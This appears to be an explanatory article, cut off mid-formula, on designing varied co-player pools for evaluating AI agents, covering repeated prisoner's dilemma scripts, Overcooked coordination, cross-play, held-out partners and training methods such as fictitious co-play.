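# Building varied co-player pools for testing AI agents

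## What is a co-player pool, and why must it be varied?

A *co-player pool* is the set of agents from which researchers draw partners to test how one AI agent, the *focal agent*, behaves towards others. Every other agent in the interaction is a *co-player*, or partner, whether it helps, competes or does some of both. The pool also includes the weight that each co-player carries in the result. Co-players may be short scripts, neural networks that learned a game by trial and error, or language models acting out characters. Evaluators use the pool to study, for example, whether an agent forgives a betrayal or exploits a partner that never retaliates.

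The choice of co-players matters because they are part of the task. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out that a change in one agent's behaviour changes the environment for all the others, so an agent that does well with one fixed set of co-players may be useless with another. In their example, a maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or most of the traffic. A test on a track full of its own cars covers only the case where they dominate the traffic.

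Some more vocabulary. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to what it does next, possibly with some randomness; game theorists usually say "strategy". The *return* is the total reward that an agent collects in an episode, meaning one complete play of the game. The *best response* to a co-player $j$ is the policy that earns the most with that co-player:

$$BR(j) = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, j)$$

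where $R(\pi, j)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ when it plays with $j$.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up with fewer points than two cooperators. When the game is repeated, players can react to each other's past moves.

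It also rules out a single best policy. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, proved that if future rounds carry enough weight, no strategy is best regardless of what strategy the other player uses. The proof needs only two opponents. The best response to a player who always defects is to defect throughout. If the other player instead cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards, the best response is never to defect, provided that later rounds carry enough weight. Suppose each round counts for a fraction $w$ of the round before. Unbroken cooperation is then worth $3/(1-w)$ and defecting throughout is worth $5 + w/(1-w)$, so cooperation scores higher when $w$ exceeds one half. The best opening move therefore depends on the opponent, and a player has to choose it before seeing the opponent do anything.

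A ten-round version with two focal agents shows how this affects a test. One agent always defects. The other plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies its co-player's previous move. The pool contains three fixed scripts, and the returns are as follows.

| Focal agent | with always cooperate | with always defect | with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
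| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

The defector's 14 comes from 5 points for exploiting tit for tat in the first round and 1 point for each of the nine rounds of mutual defection that follow. Tit for tat scores 0 in the first round and so ends with 9. With one partner of each kind, the defector averages 24.7 and tit for tat 23, so the defector looks better. Adding a second tit-for-tat partner reverses the ranking without any change to either agent, because the defector's average falls to 22 and tit for tat's rises to 24.75. If $c$, $d$ and $t$ are the shares of cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat partners in the pool, the defector leads exactly when $20c + d > 16t$, so an evaluator can get either ranking by choosing the shares.

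### The score of a pool

Both averages are cases of the standard pool score, a weighted sum of the focal agent's return with each partner:

$$S(f) = \sum_{j} w_j \, R(f, j), \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Most published scores use equal weights. For example, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses six partner types, five from various kinds of reinforcement learning and one that imitates human players. An agent that is one of the six plays with the other five, and its score is the plain average.

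Giving every partner equal weight is less neutral than it looks, because the score then depends on how many partners of each kind happen to be in the pool. The second tit-for-tat partner above doubled the weight of tit-for-tat without adding any new behaviour. Near-copies have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. How to choose weights deliberately is a separate question, especially for partners that an agent is unlikely to meet.

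A strategy's ranking can depend on the pool in real tournaments as well as in toy examples. Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran the fourteen entries, plus a random player, against each other. Tit for tat won. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the original scores using only the eight "nice" programs, those that never defect first. Among those eight, tit for tat tied for last place.

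The result is less damning than it sounds, because a pool of nice programs barely separates one from another. A match lasted 200 rounds, so unbroken cooperation was worth 600 points, and every match among the eight nice programs produced between 594 and 602. The differences in their tournament scores came from matches against the other entries, especially two that Axelrod called kingmakers, neither of which was nice. Against one of these, Downing's entry, tit for tat scored 597 points, while the program that wins the eight-way contest scored 200. Whether tit for tat is a strong policy or a mediocre one therefore depends on whether the pool includes Downing's program or something like it. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a later Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology study with 195 strategies, similarly reports that winners in Axelrod's field often failed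 against a wider variety of opponents.

### Overcooked, and partners who share a convention

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests partly conflict. Agents can do just as badly together when their interests coincide, and researchers usually study this in Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game about a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points, and an episode in the paper's experiments lasts 400 steps. The paper uses five kitchen layouts. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other; in another, neither can serve a soup alone, so they have to pass ingredients or dishes to each other. Later papers still use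 the game. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) used a version with tomatoes, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports its results separately for the original five layouts.

The easiest partner to provide for an Overcooked agent is a copy of itself. Developers use this setup, called *self-play*, both to train agents and to test them. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of human play. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents tended to rely on traffic moving in one direction for each part of the job, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and could not handle both. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way.

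A direction of travel is a *convention*, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, each of which works only if both sides use it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and gets a perfect score with its copy. Two agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same lever, and if each picks at random among the nine, they score about 0.11 on average. The sensible choice for strangers is the one that differs, the 0.9 lever, which self-play training never selects.

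To expose arbitrary conventions, researchers use *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If $J(i,k)$ is the return when agent $i$ takes the first seat and agent $k$ the second, then for $n$ agents the two averages are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J(i,i), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} J(i,k)$$

and a large gap between them means that the agents rely on habits they formed with their training partners. The gap can be enormous. Hu and colleagues trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards they can't see themselves. One training method produced agents that scored 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent would hint at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this as advice to play the second.

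*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. Hu and colleagues used the term slightly more narrowly, requiring that the partner also be trained with a method designed for meeting strangers. Most later work drops that condition, which is better for testing because there is no guarantee that agents in the real world were trained this way.

### Training pools and test pools

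Developers also use pools to train an agent with many partners, so that it doesn't come to rely on the habits of one. The *training pool* contains the partners the focal agent learns from. The *test pool* should contain only *held-out partners*, which the developers have kept out of training. Leibo and colleagues compare these partners to the test images in ImageNet, a large photo collection that researchers use to score image classifiers. No classifier may be trained on those test images.

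Holding out individual partners for the test is not enough if the same method produced both the training and test pools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *ZSC-Eval* that identical methods yield partners with similar distributions of behaviour, which makes the results unreliable. Agents trained by one method, with one reward and one kind of network, tend to share habits. A focal agent that has adapted to those habits in training meets them again in the test, so its score overstates how well it copes with unfamiliar partners.

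The Hanabi experiments give a good measure of how large the error can be. Hu and colleagues took a strong self-play agent that scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training run. Judged by that score, it copes well with strangers, but its average fell to 9.15 when it played with twenty members of a board game club. Some of the drop was due to the humans, who knew the game but weren't experts. Yet the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by the Other-Play method, which discourages arbitrary conventions and produces agents that average about 22 in cross-play. The gap between the two agents was therefore roughly one point in cross-play and more than six with humans.

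Carroll and colleagues ran into a milder form of the same problem. They trained one agent with a model that imitates human cooks, then tested it with a second imitation model, built the same way from the other half of their recordings. In this test the agent did clearly better than the self-play agents. With 60 real people, it was ahead in three kitchens and about level in the other two. Carroll and colleagues concede that the two imitation models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person. They also suspect that real people learned to work around the self-play agents' quirks, which an imitation model can't do. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

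There is some evidence on the other side. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether it is enough to test a method with one implementation and several random seeds, as researchers normally do. They varied details such as the network design and learning-rate schedule, kept the 11 of 22 implementations that played competently, and compared pairs from the same implementation with pairs from different ones. The same-implementation pairs averaged 4.89 and the others 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. But the study covers only one game, and all the partners came from one method, Other-Play, which is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The result suggests that varying seeds can substitute for varying coding details, but not that it can substitute for including other kinds of partners.

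An evaluator needs co-players from more than one training method. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports cross-play within one algorithm separately from cross-play between algorithms. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) treats the within-algorithm score as too weak to use alone, and adds 40 partners from four self-play methods that were not designed for play with unfamiliar partners.

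Overlap between the training and test pools can also be checked directly. *CooT* (2025) reports that partners in both pools earned high returns only with their own best responders, and low returns with best responders from the other pool. This is decent evidence that memorised answers wouldn't carry over. The paper also finds that training partners differ more from test partners in their choice of actions than a random policy does (0.33 against 0.30 on a standard measure of divergence). That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random policy puts some probability on every action and so is never very far from any other policy.

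### Typical behaviour or failures

People build test pools for two purposes, which require different mixes of partners. One is to estimate how well an agent will typically perform in use. The pool should then resemble the partners the agent will actually meet, in roughly the right proportions, and the weighted score is the natural summary. The other purpose is to find out where the agent fails. In that case proportions hardly matter, and the partners should place as many different demands on the agent as the budget allows, including rare ones.

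A pool that is good for estimating ordinary performance can be nearly useless for finding failures, and vice versa. Suppose an agent earns 30 with 99 partners out of 100 and nothing with the last. A representative pool gives an average of 29.7, which barely reflects the total failure, and a small representative sample may miss that partner altogether. A pool of ten deliberately different partners that includes that one gives an average of 27. This average is no guide to ordinary use, but the zero is easy to see in the list of individual returns. Wang and colleagues cite a similar argument by Knott and colleagues that average reward doesn't show whether an agent is robust.

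Even individual returns can be misleading, because the most an agent can earn depends on its partner. In the ten-round game, tit for tat earns 9 of a possible 10 with the constant defector and 30 of a possible 50 with the constant cooperator, so its lower return is closer to the maximum. For this reason, Wang and colleagues compare an agent's return with that of an approximate best response to the same partner.

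Pools for finding failures often contain partners whose exact behavior nobody would expect to encounter in practice. *PopGen* (2026) tests Overcooked agents with one cook who only fetches onions and loads the pot, and another who stands at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it. Pairing the focal agent with either cook quickly shows whether it takes over the jobs left undone.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) does something comparable with language models, in a game where six players pay towards a common target and risk a loss if they miss it. A model plays with five scripted partners of a single type and isn't told that they are scripts. The model's contribution is wasted if the partners never pay, because the group can't reach the target, and also if they always pay 4, because the group reaches it without the model. With partners who pay the fair share of 2, the best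 response is to pay nothing when the risk of loss is low and exactly the fair share when it is high. A model that always pays 2 would look like a reliable cooperator in a pool of fair-share partners, and only testing it with partners who pay 0 or 4 would show that it isn't reacting to anyone. The experiment also includes partners who copy the group. Their code is different, but they never move away from 2 either, so the best response to them is the same as to the fair-share partners.

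## What can hand-written strategies test?

The simplest co-player is a script, a short hand-written program. It needs no training, and anyone who reads it can tell what it will do next, or the probability of each action. Most scripts evaluators use come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where researchers have been collecting them since Axelrod's tournaments.

### Axelrod's field and its successors

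After tit for tat won the first tournament, Axelrod published the results and asked for new entries, this time from readers of computer hobbyist magazines as well as academics. The second tournament had 63 programs, and tit for tat won again. The payoffs stayed the same, but players no longer knew how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the final round.

Entrants to the second tournament knew how the first had gone and wrote their programs accordingly. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of these programs would have done substantially better than tit for tat in the first field. But the field had changed to one in which tit for tat does well. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that many entrants now imitated tit for tat or designed programs to get along with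 it, and that the average cooperation rate was 75%.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code for Axelrod's second tournament running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting, and defects if so. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers might have produced a different winner.

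The same team then added strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of more than 200 programs for this game. Tit for tat was still hard to beat while the original entries made up most of the field, winning in 85% of cases when one newcomer was added at a time. With all 209 newcomers added at once, it dropped out of the top 16, and the best original entry was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Tit for tat also fell below tenth place in the original field when each move had a 1% chance of flipping, because it answers an accidental defection with a defection. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology study ran 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn at random from the library. No strategy did best everywhere, and strategies tended to do well when their own cooperation rate matched that of the field.

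The library is a convenient source of test partners but a poor held-out pool. Machine-trained strategies took most of the top places in the 272-strategy tournament. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes training such strategies against more than 170 opponents, including many of the classics. The winners had therefore trained against much of the pool they later competed against.

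A large field also contains a lot of repetition. Axelrod found that a program's scores against just five of the 63 entries predicted its overall average almost perfectly, and in the reruns those five still account for about 96% of the variation. He chose the five after seeing the full results, so an evaluator can't assume that any five scripts would work as well. But the finding suggests that most of the other 58 added little information about which programs would score well.

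### What an evaluator gains from knowing the rule

When the evaluator knows a partner's rule, the best response is often easy to work out, and the evaluator can compare the focal agent's return with the return from that response. A script without randomness always responds to the same moves in the same way, so any difference between two runs comes from the focal agent. The evaluator can also change one feature at a time. For example, *suspicious tit for tat* differs from tit for tat only in opening with a defection, and *generous tit for tat* differs only in letting some defections go unpunished. If an agent does well with one strategy but badly with another that differs in a single feature, it has a problem with that feature.

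Psychologists use scripts in the same way in experiments with people, most often tit for tat or a variant of it, according to the review *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to GPT-4 and four other models that are now several generations old. The matches lasted ten rounds. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when the experimenters reordered or relabelled the options and when they tried different cover stories. They could test these changes in isolation because the partner stayed the same throughout.

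Akata and colleagues describe this behaviour as unforgiving, though they acknowledge that defection can be optimal here. The partner never retaliates, so an agent that keeps defecting after the partner's one defection earns 90 points, while an agent that forgives earns 72. GPT-4's play was therefore the best response, and an agent with no grudge would play the same way if it only wanted points. When the experimenters told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which fits the explanation that it was maximising points.

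Changing the script so that the partner defects in the first round and then plays tit for tat would separate the two explanations. An agent that cooperates throughout would still earn 72 points, while one that cooperates only in the first round would earn 50. Refusing to forgive now lowers the agent's score, so an agent that acts only to earn points would return to cooperation.

One script in the same paper does expose a mistake. In a game called Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other option reverses this. The scripted partner alternates between the options, so if GPT-4 follows the alternation, each player gets the higher score half the time. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite instead, which earns 50 points over ten rounds, while following the alternation would earn 85.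 When the experimenters asked it to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, so it could see the pattern. Asking it to make that prediction before each choice improved its coordination.

### Partners written as four probabilities

Instead of thinking up scripts one by one, an evaluator can generate them from a formula. A *memory-one* strategy looks only at the last round, which had one of four outcomes. Four numbers describe it:

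$$p = (p_{CC},\; p_{CD},\; p_{DC},\; p_{DD})$$

Each is the probability of cooperating after that outcome, with the player's own move written first. So $p_{CD}$ is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the co-player defected. The strategy also needs an opening move. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes well-known strategies this way, with the opening as a fifth number. Many familiar scripts fit the format:

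| Strategy | Opening | $p_{CC}$ | $p_{CD}$ | $p_{DC}$ | $p_{DD}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives 10%) | C | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
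| Alternator | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | C or D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Grim trigger is the usual name for the player in Axelrod's proof who never forgives a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. In the table, tit for tat and grim trigger differ only in $p_{DC}$, which determines whether a retaliating player cooperates again once its co-player does. The partner in Akata's experiment that defected once can be described the same way, as always cooperate with the opening move changed to defection.

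If every number is 0 or 1, there are $2^4 = 16$ rules, or 32 with the choice of opening. If no move is ever flipped by accident, these 32 produce only 26 different behaviours. A player that opens with C and has $p_{CC} = p_{CD} = 1$ never defects, so its other two numbers are never used, and four of the rules are the same unconditional cooperator. Another four are the same unconditional defector. A pool that weighted all 32 rules equally would therefore count each of these two partners four times.

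Allowing five values for each probability (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) gives $5^4 = 625$ rules, not counting the choice of opening move. This grid contains hundreds of unnamed partners, which can help find failures that a list of classic strategies would miss. It is still coarse, and generous tit for tat with 10% forgiveness, for example, falls between two grid points.

A memory-one rule can't count or keep a record, so it can't wait for two defections in a row before retaliating, or wait until round ten to defect. *Gradual*, another well-known script, keeps a running total of its co-player's defections. It answers each new defection with as many defections as the total, then cooperates twice to make peace. Other strategies use their opening moves as a password, or "handshake". Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition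 mechanisms*, found that evolutionary training sometimes produced handshakes, which helped strategies resist invasion by others.

Listing every deterministic rule soon becomes impossible as memory gets longer. With two remembered rounds there are 16 possible histories, and so $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ rules. With three rounds there are $2^{64}$ rules, or about 18 billion billion.

### Language models against scripts

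Evaluators now use these scripts mainly to test language models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments, six of which mixed ten scripts with models from Google and OpenAI. The scripts included most of those in the table above, along with Gradual and a *Bayesian* player that guesses which simple strategy it faces and plays the best response. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, which the models knew. The tournaments had five phases, and after each one successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The cooperation rates in the three main tournaments with the newer models were as follows.

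| Chance of ending after each round | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The striking gap between the models in the last row has little to do with the scripts. It reflects how each model responded to the announced odds. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, three matches in four last only one round, and about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a model makes before it has seen its partner do anything. Seven of the ten scripts open by cooperating, so those seven behave identically in a one-round match.

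The row also mixes results from different pools. Selection had removed gpt-4o-mini by the third phase, and by the fourth only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat were left, so much of Gemini's figure comes from games against its own copies. To compare models, an evaluator would do better to keep the pool fixed.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) used a fixed set of scripts to test 25 models in 38 games, with 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds per match. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that range depends on the partners, because Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its co-player had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. A model that responded at those rates and opened by cooperating, as Opus almost always did, would cooperate in more than nine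 rounds out of ten with a constant cooperator and about one in seven with a constant defector. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate would vary little between pools, since it cooperated 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after a defection.

Affonso calls the newest Gemini models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger, because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. But tit for tat never does either. The two strategies differ only after a round in which the player retaliated and the co-player cooperated, when tit for tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. Affonso's measure averages those rounds with rounds of mutual cooperation. Measuring the probability of cooperation after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, as Payne and Alloui-Cros do, would distinguish the two strategies, but each estimate would rest on little data because the nine frontier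 models in Affonso's study met each script only once per game.

His round-by-round figures are more informative than the average cooperation rate, which hides how differently the models played the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten.

Newer studies use more repetitions but fewer scripts. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests four models, including gpt-5.2 and claude-haiku-4-5, against always cooperate, always defect, random and tit for tat, with ten rounds per match and 30 runs per condition. If the program can't parse a model's answer after one retry, it records a defection. A formatting error therefore looks the same in the record as a deliberate defection, and tit for tat retaliates for it in the next round.

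### Scripted cooks

Scripts are harder to write for games with space and movement. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes scripts for OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe changes after every delivery and a wrong dish loses points. Its benchmark, ICRL4AHT, trains agents on data from 80 partners made by reinforcement learning and tests them with scripted ones, so the training and test partners are made by different methods.

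The scripts come in four families, which the authors order from least to most able to work alone. Each has adjustable settings. The *recipe-aware* cook looks up the recipe and follows it, with set chances of idling or picking the wrong ingredient. The *territory* cook keeps to its part of the kitchen, and has variants that block narrow passages, hoard items or invade the other cook's area. The *assembly-line* cook fetches ingredients, or plates and delivers, or switches between the two. The *utility-greedy* cook scores eight possible jobs at every step and does the one with the highest score:

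$$\text{score}(i) = w_i v_i - w_{\text{dist}}\, d_i + w_{\text{inertia}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = i_{\text{prev}}]$$

$w_i$ is the weight on job $i$, $v_i$ is how useful the job is right now, $d_i$ is the distance to it, and the last term is a bonus for continuing the current job. An evaluator can change the weights to get a cook with different priorities and still know exactly what those priorities are.

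The focal agents were two kinds of sequence model meant to adapt to a partner from the history of play, without further training. In one of the kitchens, the two had the same average score, and an agent that acted at random scored nearly as well.

| Scripted partner | Both learned agents | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Assembly line | 12.0 | 10.9 |
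| Utility-greedy | 40.0 | 38.9 |

Averaged over the six kitchens in this part of the benchmark, one learned agent scored 8.1 and the other 7.4, the same as the random agent. The learned agents' returns also didn't rise as they saw more of a partner, which is the better evidence that they weren't adapting.

The scores mostly measure the scripts. The utility-greedy cook does the whole job alone in this kitchen, so the focal agent hardly matters. The zeros at the other end are ambiguous, since a partner that contributes almost nothing may leave little for anyone to earn. An approximate best response to each script, the benchmark Wang and colleagues use, would show how much a capable agent could have earned. The scores do separate the agents in one kitchen, where the learned agents scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the recipe-aware cook and the random agent scored 0. This gap is partly due to the scoring,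 because an agent that never delivers anything can't lose points for a wrong dish.

### What scripts leave out

The scripts in all these studies communicate only through their moves. They can't make a promise, ask for an explanation or persuade a partner, so they can't be used to test how an agent responds to a partner who does. Adding a few fixed sentences wouldn't help much, since the script couldn't answer a reply. There is some sign that models behave differently with partners more like themselves. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, which had three language models and only two scripts, Gemini's cooperation rate rose to 92.5%. Payne and Alloui-Cros think it recognised that its opponents were not simple automatons. But apart from the random player, that pool also had no script that defects unprovoked, such as suspicious tit for tat or alternator, so Gemini may just have had less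 to retaliate against.

Models may also have read about the scripts. Tit for tat and grim trigger are textbook examples, and Payne and Alloui-Cros report that models often worked out which classic strategy they were facing and adjusted. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) makes this easier than necessary by identifying the game in its prompt as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Akata and Affonso label the options with neutral letters, which hides the names but not the pattern of moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. That is fair for a memorised winning strategy, but tit for tat is just as recognisable when the match length is random. One check would be to replace each classic with a nearby unnamed strategy from the memory-one grid. If an agent does much worse with a replacement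 that rewards the same play, it was probably relying on what it had read.

Hand-picked scripts also cover only the behaviour that someone thought to write down. In Affonso's data, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its co-player cooperated and 22.2% after its co-player defected, which matches no strategy he knows of in the literature. A grid of memory-one rules includes partners with this backwards tendency, but only because one round of the prisoner's dilemma has just four outcomes to list, whereas a cooking game has too many.

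Scripts also take much more work to write as games get more complex. Tit for tat takes a single line in Axelrod's surviving Fortran code. A scripted cook needs a route planner, a recipe tracker and around ten settings. Even with all that, Jing and colleagues list a finite set of partners and a single game among their benchmark's limitations. Their cooks also never change their policy in response to the focal agent. None of this code works in a game without a kitchen, so someone has to write new scripts for each environment, unless a language model writes them or training produces the partners instead.

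## How do training methods produce partners that differ?

Reinforcement learning can produce partners for any game that has a reward, so nobody has to write a route planner for each new kitchen. But an evaluator can't choose how those partners will behave. Ten runs of the same training code may produce ten different partners or ten near-copies of one, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the networks' weights. Training methods differ in how strongly, if at all, they encourage partners to behave differently.

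### Copying and mutating learners

*Population-based training* runs several learners in parallel, each with its own training settings, such as the learning rate. Every so often, the program overwrites a weak learner with a copy of a strong one and makes small random changes to the copied settings. Developers use it mainly to find good settings without a manual search. Carroll and colleagues used it in Overcooked, with a population of three.

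Population-based training, which replaces weaker learners with mutated copies of stronger ones, is a weak source of variety. A copy at first plays exactly like the original, because the mutation changes only how it learns. In multi-player games the learners often practise with each other too, which favours whichever convention is already more common. Suppose a share $x$ of the population uses convention A and the rest use B, and a pair scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With random pairing, an A player averages $x$ and a B player averages $1-x$. If A starts at 60%, its users average 0.6 and B's users average 0.4, so learning and copying both push the population further towards A.

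Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, note that agents that train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing the same way, even without copying. They also suspect that a population of three was too small to stay varied, and cite earlier evidence that population-based training is less reliable with ten learners or fewer.

### Fictitious co-play

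In the same 2021 paper, Strouse and colleagues kept the partners apart during training. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has four steps.

1. Train 32 agents separately, each by self-play. The runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Each run lasts a billion game steps, and the program saves a copy of the agent every ten million.
2. Keep three of the saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from each run: the untrained network, the fully trained agent, and the copy whose reward is closest to half the final reward. This gives 96 partners.
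3. Freeze all 96, so that they never learn anything more.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96 until it approximates a best response to the whole pool.

Freezing the partners forces the new agent to do all the adapting. If they could still learn, they would adjust to the new agent, and the group could settle into one shared convention.

The seeds vary conventions only by chance. Small differences in the starting weights might make one cook slightly more likely to walk clockwise, and self-play then reinforces the habit. But nothing in the method prevents all 32 runs from producing cooks that walk clockwise. If a convention emerges in 5% of runs, the chance that none of the 32 runs produces it is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%. If it emerges in 1% of runs, that chance is about 72%. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might need an unrealistically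 large pool.

Checkpoints mainly vary skill. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and a half-trained cook makes some deliveries but wastes a lot of time. Checkpoints require no extra training, since the program passes through these stages anyway. They also mattered more than anything else Strouse and colleagues varied. The table gives average deliveries per episode for agents trained on four versions of the pool.

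| Test partner | Full pool | Plus varied network designs | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained, varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Two of the three test groups come from the same method as the training pool, so those results are biased in favor of fictitious co-play. The human model does not come from that method, and results with it show the same drop. Strouse and colleagues also varied the number of runs. With the human model as partner, four runs gave 8.4 deliveries, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8. Twelve partners from four runs, including early checkpoints, were therefore much better for training than 32 fully trained partners from 32 runs. In this game at least, practice with clumsy partners helped more than practice with many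 conventions.

The results with human partners were similar. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute episodes and earned ten cents per dish. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play and one trained without the early checkpoints. Participants also preferred it, though its lead over the agent trained with a human model was slight (p = 0.047). A likely reason for the difference in deliveries is that people often stood still. Untrained and half-trained partners often do this too, so an agent trained with them has practised for it, while an agent trained only with skilled copies of itself has not.

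If the 96 partners were used as a test pool, they would need different weights. With equal weights, a third of the score would depend on untrained networks, which all play almost the same random way. Hardly any agent could score well with them in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone. An evaluator could keep one or two to check whether the focal agent copes with a useless partner, and give most of the weight to the trained partners.

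### Rewarding differences in behaviour

Instead of hoping that the seeds produce variety, a developer can make variety part of what the partners train for. The usual recipe trains a set of partners $D$ to minimise

$$L(D) = -\sum_{\pi \in D} J(\pi,\pi) + \alpha\, C(D)$$

where $J(\pi,\pi)$ is a partner's self-play return, $C(D)$ is a number that falls as the partners become more different, and $\alpha$ sets how much difference counts relative to playing well. The methods disagree about how to measure difference.

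*TrajeDi*, short for trajectory diversity, compares whole episodes. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one episode. Let $P_i(\tau)$ be the probability that partner $i$, playing with its copy, produces trajectory $\tau$, and let $\bar P(\tau)$ be the average of these probabilities over all $n$ partners. TrajeDi uses a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in its basic form is

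$$JSD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\tau} P_i(\tau)\log\frac{P_i(\tau)}{\bar P(\tau)}$$

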